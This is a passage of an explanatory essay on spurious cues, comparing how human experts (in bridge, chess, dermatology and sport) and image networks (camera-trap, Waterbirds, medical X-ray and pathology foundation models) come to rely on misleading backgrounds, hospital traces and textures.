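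Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. This is a fair objection to using the study as evidence that expertise makes people rigid in their own field. It matters less for the question of what happens to learned cues in a new setting, since that question requires the setting to change. Experts in the study seem to have kept using cues from ordinary bridge that the new rules had made misleading. But they also had no practice with the new rules, and either cause could have slowed their adaptation. Their moves could help to separate the two causes, because experts who followed an old cue would repeatedly make the move that was right under the old rules.

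A study of baseball fans by Jennifer Wiley (1998) better isolates the influence of old knowledge. People had to find one word that goes with three others. For example, "plate", "broken" and "shot" all go with "glass", but a baseball fan may get stuck on "home plate". Bilalić and colleagues report that people who knew more about baseball did worse on items where that knowledge suggested a wrong answer. The fans had the knowledge they needed but relied on a misleading cue, although solving word puzzles is very different from the work of an expert.

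One result of this kind has not held up. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of a liquid's surface in a tilted container. They suggested that people who serve drinks picture the liquid in a way that prevents spills but gives the wrong answer in the test. In a better controlled replication two years later, people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

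### Dark skin and left-handed opponents

Doctors see many skin diseases mostly on light skin, in textbooks and, in many countries, in their patients. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh and colleagues (2024) showed 364 photographs of 46 diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors gave their top three diagnoses for each picture, and an answer counted as correct if any of the three was right. Dermatologists were correct 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, a relative drop of about a tenth for dermatologists and a fifth for primary-care doctors.

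Doctors' errors on dark skin seem to come mainly from missing experience. Inflamed skin usually looks pink or red on a light-skinned person but may look purple, brown or grey on a dark-skinned one, and a doctor who has rarely seen those colours may not recognise them. The same training could also produce a shortcut. A doctor who has learned that inflamed skin is red may wrongly conclude from the lack of redness that the skin is healthy, rather than guess. The accuracy figures don't separate these two errors. Researchers could separate them by checking whether doctors miss inflammation on dark skin more often than they mistake one inflammatory disease for another.

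Neural networks have the same difficulty. For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of skin conditions, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. They used the photographs to test three existing programs that classify such conditions as harmless or malignant. The programs did worse on these photographs than in their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin.

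After Daneshjou and colleagues trained the programs further on the new photographs, the gap in performance between light and dark skin closed. This fits a lack of experience with dark skin, because more examples were enough to fix it. But those examples could also have corrected a false rule, such as "not red, therefore harmless".

Help from a network can make doctors more accurate without closing the gap in their accuracy between skin tones. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, suggestions from a program that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin raised both groups of doctors' accuracy by more than a third. But the primary-care doctors improved more on light skin than on dark, so their gap widened.

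Athletes have a similar problem with left-handed opponents, whom they meet less often. In *The advantage of being left-handed in interactive sports*, Hagemann (2009) asked 108 men, half of them left-handed and ranging from novice to expert, to watch film clips of tennis strokes and predict where the ball would go. They did worse when the player on the screen was left-handed. In *On the advantage of being left-handed in volleyball*, Loffing and colleagues (2012) gave 18 skilled players and 18 novices a similar task with volleyball attacks. Both groups had more trouble with left-handers, but the attacker's handedness affected the skilled players' accuracy more. The difference was largest when the clip stopped before the hand touched the ball, so that viewers could use only the attacker's movements.

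Loffing and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy against left-handers to unfamiliarity. The larger effect in skilled players fits that explanation, because they have learned to read right-handers' movements, while novices can't read either kind of attacker well. But the skilled players could also be relying on a spurious cue, by reading left-handers as if they were right-handed. Both explanations predict a drop in overall accuracy, but they predict different errors. Players who lack experience with left-handers should predict their shots at close to chance, whereas players who misapply a cue should often choose the opposite side from the one where the ball goes.

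### Stronger chess players are harder to trap

Bilalić and colleagues tested whether the best chess players are the easiest to mislead, as they should be if skill consisted only of fixed habits. They used a type of problem that Abraham Luchins made famous in 1942. Luchins gave people several puzzles that one long method could solve, then puzzles that also had a much shorter solution. More than 80% kept using the long method. When a later puzzle could be solved only by the short method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

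In the first chess experiment, players looked for the shortest win in a position with two solutions. One was a smothered mate in five moves, a pattern that all young players learn, and the other was a less familiar mate in three. Players who missed the mate in three then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that only the mate in three worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second version.

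| Players | Found the short mate when the familiar one was possible | Found it when the familiar one was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | Not tested |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| 8 class A players | Not tested | 63% |
| 8 class B players | Not tested | 13% |
| 8 class C players (average) | Not tested | 0% |

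The familiar pattern reduced the candidate masters to the level of average players, whom they would normally beat easily. Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The grandmasters found it in a median of 7 seconds, while the players who failed gave up after 8 or 9 seconds, so the grandmasters didn't succeed by searching longer. Twelve other experts who were shown both solutions badly underestimated the effect, predicting that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

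A second experiment, with more ordinary positions and 36 new expert players, gave a similar ranking. On average, 92% of the international masters and grandmasters found the best move, compared with 69% of the masters and 35% of the candidate masters.

In both experiments, the familiar cue was still partly valid, since the pattern did lead to a win or a clear advantage and only kept players from finding something better. The cue in the third experiment was closer to a spurious one. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw three positions. A standard plan worked in the first but failed in the second, where a bishop stood on a different square. All twelve solved both positions, which they knew well. In the third, the bishop was still on the square that had ruled out the plan, but a knight had also moved, and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the seven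 masters and candidate masters did.

Most of the players who failed had thought of the right plan and rejected it. They had learned to treat the bishop's position as a sign that the plan would fail, and kept doing so when this was no longer true. The grandmasters weren't satisfied with the alternatives, so they examined the plan again and saw what the knight's move had changed. There were only twelve players, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is the same as in the larger experiments.

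Bilalić and colleagues attribute this flexibility to knowledge. A grandmaster has probably met the less familiar solutions more often and can recall them quickly once the search begins. If so, this advantage might not extend to a change that is new to everyone, such as a new rule about who leads in bridge. Dane proposes another explanation in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, which is that rigidity depends on the task environment and where people direct their attention as well as on expertise. Chess players constantly meet positions that require exceptions to a rule of thumb, whereas the rule about who leads in bridge never changes.

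A novice who can't use a cue loses little when it stops working, so experts can lose more than novices and still judge better. The bridge and wine experts remained better than the novices after the change, even where it hurt them more. The chess results also don't show that a beginner would have done better than a trapped expert. When Bilalić and colleagues showed the first problem to some players below candidate master, all of them missed the short solution.

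### Experts who notice that something is wrong

Klein's best-known example is a fire lieutenant who led a crew into a house with what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, the living room was too hot for such a fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards.

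A novice might have missed the danger, because noticing that a fire is too hot and too quiet requires knowing what similar fires are usually like. The lieutenant also had several cues that didn't fit together, which was a warning the ward doctor doesn't get from the rash.

The case comes from an interview after the event. Researchers can learn from such interviews what an expert noticed, but not how often experts in similar danger notice nothing. To measure that, they would have to present experts with both normal and abnormal cases and count false alarms as well as misses. False alarms matter because a commander who left every burning house early would never be caught by a basement fire, but would let many houses burn down.

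### How few studies test experts at work

In 2008, Bilalić and colleagues called the evidence on whether experts are flexible "sparse and unconvincing". Much of the research still uses trainees or game players. The Bordeaux tasters were undergraduates, and the doctors who misread the electrocardiograms were residents. Parr and colleagues tested people who worked with wine, but in a task with dyed samples and no tasting. The dermatology experiment is unusual because it tested hundreds of practising doctors on a difference they meet in real patients, although the doctors saw only photographs and could not examine anyone or ask questions.

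None of these experiments followed professionals who changed workplaces, like the ward doctor in the example. Such a study would compare newcomers' diagnoses with those of equally experienced doctors who had always worked in the clinic. If the newcomers did worse mainly on patients with the rash, and kept diagnosing the disease they knew from the ward, the old cue would be the likely cause. If they did worse on every condition that was rare on the ward, lack of experience with those conditions would be more likely.

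## How do image networks come to rely on backgrounds and hospital marks?

Researchers can easily test how an image network performs in different settings. They train it on pictures from some places, test it on pictures from others, and compare the errors. They can also change a picture's background without changing the object.

An image network turns a picture into a probability for each possible label. During training, a program computes a loss for each picture, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. The lower that probability, the larger the loss. The program repeatedly adjusts the network's connections to reduce the average loss over all the training pictures.

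If a set of pictures shows two kinds of animal in equal numbers, a network that always gives each label a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If the background indicates the right animal in 95% of the pictures, the network can cut its loss to 0.20 without using the animal's shape, by giving a probability of 95% to whichever animal the background suggests. The loss doesn't depend on why a feature predicts the label, so grass in the background can be as useful for lowering it as the animal's hooves.

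People create spurious predictors when they collect data, mostly without meaning to. A fixed camera photographs the same rocks behind every animal that passes. Hospitals differ in their equipment and in the patients they admit. Doctors mark the moles that worry them, and treatment changes the outcomes that later serve as labels.

### Animals in new places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to name 15 kinds of animal in pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph whatever sets them off. The training pictures came from ten locations in the American Southwest. The network was wrong on 19% of new pictures from those locations and on 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the region. Both sets of locations had a similar overall mix of animals, but the mix differed from one location to another, so the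 background at a familiar location was a clue to the animal.

These figures alone don't show that the network used this clue. Beery and colleagues also trained a network on pictures cropped closely around the animal, which removes most of the scenery. The error fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so it was still more than twice as high at new locations. Perhaps the remaining strip of background was enough for the network to recognise a location. But the new cameras also differed in lighting and angle, and a network might fail on a bobcat photographed from above because its training pictures included none from that angle. The study measures how much the error rises at new locations but doesn't separate these causes.

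### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the background by cutting objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the objects into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and musical instruments. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the object removed, named the missing object's class correctly 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

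A network could still ignore the background when the object is visible. Xiao and colleagues therefore tested networks on two sets of pictures with pasted objects, one with backgrounds from other pictures of the same class and one with backgrounds chosen at random. Both sets contained the same objects and the same traces of pasting, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the backgrounds. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower with random backgrounds in networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points lower in networks trained on all of ImageNet. Preliminary tests did not explain why the drop was smaller in the second group.

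For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure because the researchers searched for the most misleading backgrounds. It doesn't mean that a network in ordinary use would get most objects wrong.

Image networks so far still rely on backgrounds, although more accurate networks tended to do so less. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 image models, including several that learned from pictures paired with text. They pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Every model was less accurate when the background was less related to the object, with a drop of about 9 to 19 points across the full range. With the object removed, six representative models still picked its exact label out of 1,000 in 13% of cases on average.

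The measure of relatedness came from image classifiers, so it partly reflects which things such classifiers treat as similar. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy with measures from other image models, but not when they measured relatedness using a dictionary of word meanings or a model's text labels. Most backgrounds lowered accuracy as they became less related to the object, but a minority raised it, and these were more often scenes with people's rooms and belongings than scenes of nature.

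One widely used model divides a picture into small squares and then combines what it extracts from each. In some of its errors, many squares indicated the right object but the combined answer was wrong, so the model had extracted the core cue and failed to use it. A simple correction that went back to the squares raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points.

### The arithmetic of Waterbirds

Researchers often measure reliance on backgrounds with Waterbirds, a collection of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

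| Learner | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that uses only the background | 95% | 0% |
| The network after one pass through the training pictures | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| The network after full training | 97.3% | 60.0% |

The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. The first row follows from how the collection was built, and the other two come from tests on new pictures. After one pass, the network's scores were close to those of the background rule. With full training, its average rose to 97.3%, which would look excellent on its own, but in the worst group it did little better than chance.

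Average accuracy hides this because the rare pictures hardly affect it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures. If they are the worst group, getting 40% of them wrong lowers the fully trained network's average accuracy by only half a percentage point. If it got every one of them wrong, its average would still be 96.6%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set, so that there were enough rare pictures to measure, and then weighted the average to match the proportions in training.

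The fully trained network correctly classified all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land. It may have memorised them individually, which would help little with new pictures. Checking its accuracy on the training pictures, even group by group, would therefore not have revealed the problem, which appeared only on new pictures of waterbirds on land.

The same gap appears in ordinary photographs as in the artificial images of pasted birds. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst group.

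### How people use the scene

People use backgrounds too. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed people photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name one object in each. When the rest of the photograph was missing, people correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. The full scene made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. Even a blurred scene helped. People seem to rely on the scene mainly when they can't make out the object.

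A network that Zhang and colleagues designed for the task showed a similar pattern, with ratios of 2.5 and 1.05. The comparison is rough, because the people could type any word while the network chose from 55 labels.

Using a background this way is sensible, because a small grey blur beside a keyboard is probably a computer mouse. Relying on the background causes mistakes when it outweighs an object that is easy to see, as it did in many of the swapped pictures.

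In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how well people and networks recognise objects that don't fit their surroundings. They used a simulated home to make 15,773 pictures in which an object might float in the air, appear in an unlikely room, or be up to four times its normal size. They report that people recognised objects reliably despite these changes, and that their own network did much the same, while other networks did worse.

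Their network makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and the scene together. It also estimates its confidence in the first prediction as a number *p* between 0 and 1. The final answer is *p* times the first prediction plus (1 − *p*) times the second, so a clear view of the object outweighs a misleading scene.

Reliance on the scene may not explain all of the other networks' failures. All the networks had trained on real photographs, and the simulated pictures also differed from those photographs in ways unrelated to where the objects were.

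### Hospitals, ink and asthma

In medicine, the equivalent of a background is any trace of where, how or why someone took the picture. In an early demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays.

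The network's score was how often it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the X-rays purely by institution would have scored 0.861 on the two institutions' combined data, and networks could tell the two institutions' X-rays apart almost perfectly. The pneumonia network could therefore have raised its score by using the institution as a cue, although the drop in Indiana could also have had other causes.

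A doctor who has only worked at Mount Sinai can't learn to use the hospital as a sign of illness, because it is the same for every patient. The cue appeared when the researchers pooled data from different hospitals. Pooling usually makes a training set more varied, which should help, but it also adds a spurious cue if the hospitals' patients have different rates of illness.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined X-rays of infected patients from new collections with X-rays of uninfected people from older ones. This was especially risky because any difference between the collections predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that networks trained on such data did very well on new X-rays from the same collections and much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The networks responded to features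 such as the text and markers at the edges of the image. Taking the X-rays of infected and uninfected people from the same region of Spain did not solve the problem.

Ink drawn by doctors can also become a cue. Dermatologists often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole before removing it, so ink may be more common in pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial network on pictures of 107 harmless moles, with and without surgical ink. The network mistook 17 of the moles for melanoma without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the marked pictures, the number fell to 3. The moles were the same, so the network's inexperience with a type of mole can't explain the difference. The researchers inferred that it had learned the cue from marked melanomas in its training pictures.

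A treatment can create a spurious cue even if every record is accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But another program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

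Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks, which had probably learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death and might have learned other patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 patients and found the same association.

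Whether asthma is a spurious cue here depends on how the prediction is used. Asthma correctly predicts who will survive if hospitals keep treating patients as before. It is misleading for deciding who can safely stay at home, because a hospital that sent patients with asthma home would withdraw the intensive care that made the prediction true.

Like the typhoid doctor, the hospitals changed the outcomes, but they did so by preventing the deaths they feared. The doctors who treated the asthma patients were unlikely to conclude that asthma protects people, because they knew why those patients had gone to intensive care. A network trained only on patients' condition on arrival and their outcomes doesn't have that information. Data on untreated patients would correct the network, but withholding treatment to collect it would be unethical.

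### Pathology models and the hospital's signature

The networks in these medical studies were small by today's standards, but much larger ones have the same weakness. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories cut, stain and scan. Each laboratory does this a little differently, and the differences are visible in the images.

A pathology foundation model is a large network that turns a small patch of a tissue image into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Its developers train it on millions of patches, usually without diagnoses. Other researchers then train a small classifier on the representations for a particular job, such as detecting tumours.

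Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, explain that the first stage of training favours anything that recurs in the images, including the colour of a stain or the mark of a scanner. This stage involves no diagnoses, so a link between hospital and disease can't be why these models encode the hospital. The danger comes in the second stage, when a classifier can use these traces if they happen to predict the diagnosis.

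The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, has slides from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each of its source codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that can recognise the source of a slide can therefore identify the type of cancer without examining the cells.

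De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced the Robustness Index in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* to measure whether tissue or hospital matters more in a representation. They took 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 patches whose representations were most similar to each one. The index is the number of these neighbours that share the patch's cancer type divided by the number that share its centre, with both counts summed over all patches.

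A later version of the index, which belongs to a set of tests called PathoROB, leaves out neighbours that share both properties or neither, because their similarity could come from either source. It divides the number that share only the tissue type by the number that share exactly one of the two. Suppose a patch has these 50 neighbours:

| Cancer type | Medical centre | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
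| Same | Same | 25 |
| Same | Different | 5 |
| Different | Same | 15 |
| Different | Different | 5 |

The original index is (25 + 5) / (25 + 15), or 0.75. The later one is 5 / (5 + 15), or 0.25. The original can exceed 1, while the later one runs from 0 to 1, so their scores are not comparable. When the two middle rows are equal, the original index is 1 and the later one is 0.5. Below those values, the centre has more influence on the neighbours than the cancer does.

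Of the ten models that de Jong and colleagues tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest score they discuss, 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from Phikon-v2's representations with 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%. Another classifier labelled each patch by the patches with the most similar Phikon-v2 representations. When it chose the wrong cancer type, the closest patch of that type came from the same centre as the misclassified patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. There was no evidence of this kind for doctors who misdiagnose dark skin.

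Newer and larger tests gave similar results. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build PathoROB, reported in June 2026 that the hospital a patch came from could be identified from current models' representations with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

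A weakness of the index is that it can score each model on a different minority of patches. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images, and found that for every model, more than half of the patches had no neighbour that counted towards the index.

One proposed margin scores each patch by comparing two average distances. The first, *a*, is the patch's average distance to the five most similar patches with the same tissue type from other hospitals. The second, *b*, is its average distance to the five most similar patches with a different tissue type from the same hospital. The margin is (*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *a*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, the margin is −0.2, which means that the hospital affects the patch's similarity to other patches more than tissue type does.

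On Camelyon, 13 of the 20 models had a positive median margin and 7 had a negative one. The margin was zero or less for 99% of patches in Hibou-L, the worst model, and for 13% even in Virchow2, which tied for the best median. Yet simple classifiers could tell tumour from normal tissue with at least 93% accuracy in all 20 models, so testing tumour detection on familiar hospitals would hardly have distinguished them.

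Grisi and colleagues tested how much classifiers use the hospital's trace by training some on data in which they progressively strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, and the rankings by margin and by accuracy loss agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The agreement was weaker on hospitals outside the training data, at 0.64 to 0.85, probably because tissue images from those hospitals also differ from the training images.

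### Newer models

In 2026, two groups greatly reduced the hospital's influence on existing models by training them further. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* did the same for seven models, using images of matching tissue in different stains and from different scanners. The table gives the later version of the index for the five models that both groups used.

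| Model | Before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Filiot and colleagues used a program to group Phikon-v2's representations of the Camelyon patches by similarity. Before the extra training, the groups matched the hospitals fairly well and the tumours not at all. Afterwards, they matched the tumours and not the hospitals, although the training had included none of the five hospitals. But Phikon, the older version, reached an index of only 0.63.

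The gains in the last column may be slightly overstated, because that group used the index to decide when to stop training. But all seven models also improved on separate cancer classification tasks that played no part in that decision, so it is unlikely that the training merely taught them to do well on the index.

Developers have also started to compete on robustness. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its model was the most robust of those compared. Aignostics, a company that helped develop the model, also helped create PathoROB, so confirmation from an unconnected group would be valuable.

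How models rank for robustness depends on the kind of change researchers test. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* describes a test that simulates different staining conditions. In that test, UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1 were more robust than Virchow2, contrary to earlier reports. Images from different hospitals vary in stain, scanner and patients, and a model may be more robust to one of these differences than to another.

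Models can also pick up marks specific to a single slide. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven models on nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from one institution. Simple classifiers using the models' representations could tell which slide a patch came from 81–90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. They were also 20 to 27 points better at grading the tissue if they had trained on other patches from the same slide. Some of that gap is expected, since patches from the same patient resemble each other. HistoEncoder, the model whose representations made the slide easiest to identify, was also the most accurate on new slides, at 60%. It had trained only on prostate tissue and may have recorded more detail of every kind, whether or not it helped with grading.

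## Do networks use texture where people use shape?

A network can go wrong by relying on the wrong feature of an object, as well as on things outside it such as backgrounds and hospital marks. Grey, wrinkled skin is a good cue for recognising living elephants in photographs, but not for recognising a bronze statue or a child's drawing of one. People recognise all three easily, presumably by their shape.

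Texture is therefore a spurious cue only when a learner moves to a setting where surfaces look different. If networks rely on texture much more than people do, they should fail in such settings while people succeed. One well-known experiment found a large difference of this kind, and researchers have argued since then about what it measured.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. A CNN examines small patches of a picture, then combines the results over larger and larger areas. The test pictures came from a program that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Given a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, it produces a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

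The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories such as cats, bottles and trucks. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture, and said there was no right or wrong answer.

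The result is a number called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither cue don't count. If a network classifies 20 of 100 pictures by shape, 60 by texture and the other 20 as something else, its shape bias is 25%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many later studies also used, had a shape bias of 22.1%.

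Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks can do well on ImageNet without learning shapes. A network that could only combine evidence from squares of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an outline, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers then gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On this version, the same kind of network reached only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They concluded that the preference for texture came from the training data and not from the network's design.

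### Problems with the pictures

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of the experiment. First, the texture pictures contained more than texture. They kept their colours, and the "texture" of a man-made object was often a picture of many copies of it, such as rows of bottles, so the repainted pictures could contain small bottle shapes. Second, the texture covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture would get more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's. Third, the response icons shown to people were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape when they were unsure.

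Good evidence supports the criticism about backgrounds. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks on the pictures with the background texture removed. Shape bias rose substantially, although the networks and shapes were unchanged. It rose about as much as it does in the original test when networks are trained on repainted pictures.

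Many of the pictures are also hard to make out. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a sample of them. People's agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People in the original experiment may therefore have preferred shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

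### Removing one cue at a time

Images with conflicting cues show which cue determines the answer, but in ordinary photographs the cues agree. To find out how much recognition depends on each cue when they agree, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy.

Cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupted the object's overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up smaller parts, such as an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges weakened the texture, and converting the picture to grey removed the colour. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the same 800 photographs. This time people chose from written category names instead of silhouettes, and could also answer "not clear".

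The table shows how much of its original accuracy each kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

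The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased toward texture and rely mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced this reliance, and CLIP came close to people in every column. Part of that improvement may come from training on similar pictures, since some modern methods hide or cut up parts of the training pictures, much as the shuffling does.

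But the same table supports a version of the original claim. When the texture was weakened, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. The network may have relied on local shape even more than on texture, but it relied on texture far more than people did.

Comparing losses between columns is risky because the changes differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues could still lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

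Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every picture with a fixed set of measurements that did not come from a neural network, and calculated how far apart the categories were compared with the spread within each category. If *J* is this ratio, the damage that a change does is:

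damage = 1 − (*J* after the change / *J* before it)

A damage score of 0 means the categories are as distinct as before, and 0.5 means half of the separation is gone. The researchers then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which bends shapes. At similar damage scores, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

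This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but the matching may not be the only reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with warping. In a preliminary test without matching, which used one fixed strength each of blurring and warping, four of the five CNNs lost more performance from blurring. Blurring also weakens the edges that define a shape, so some of that loss may not be due to texture.

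I put more weight on comparisons within a column of the table, where people and networks saw the same pictures. These comparisons don't require deciding how much blurring equals how much shuffling. In every column, the basic ResNet-50 lost more than people did.

 

### What the ratio hides

Shape bias is a ratio, and Kim and colleagues point out that very different networks can have the same ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise only because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

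This seems to happen with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on pictures with tiny changes designed to mislead it. Shape preference on the original test rises sharply after this training, but when Kim and colleagues measured the two abilities separately, neither had improved.

The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. ImageNet networks choose from 1,000 labels, but the test counts only a few of them. If a network's top guesses for a picture are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and rabbit isn't permitted, the network gets credit for recognising a cat. With all labels allowed, CNNs named the shape in 4% of the original pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages imply shape biases of 16% and 40%, respectively. People also had only 16 answers to choose from, so restricting the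 networks' labels makes the comparison fairer, but it hides how often the networks recognised neither cue.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 pictures from 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Each picture presents its cue in a clean form, and people's agreement was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. A network earns 1 point for a picture if it ranks the right label first among all its labels, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Its average over the shape or texture pictures is its sensitivity to that cue.

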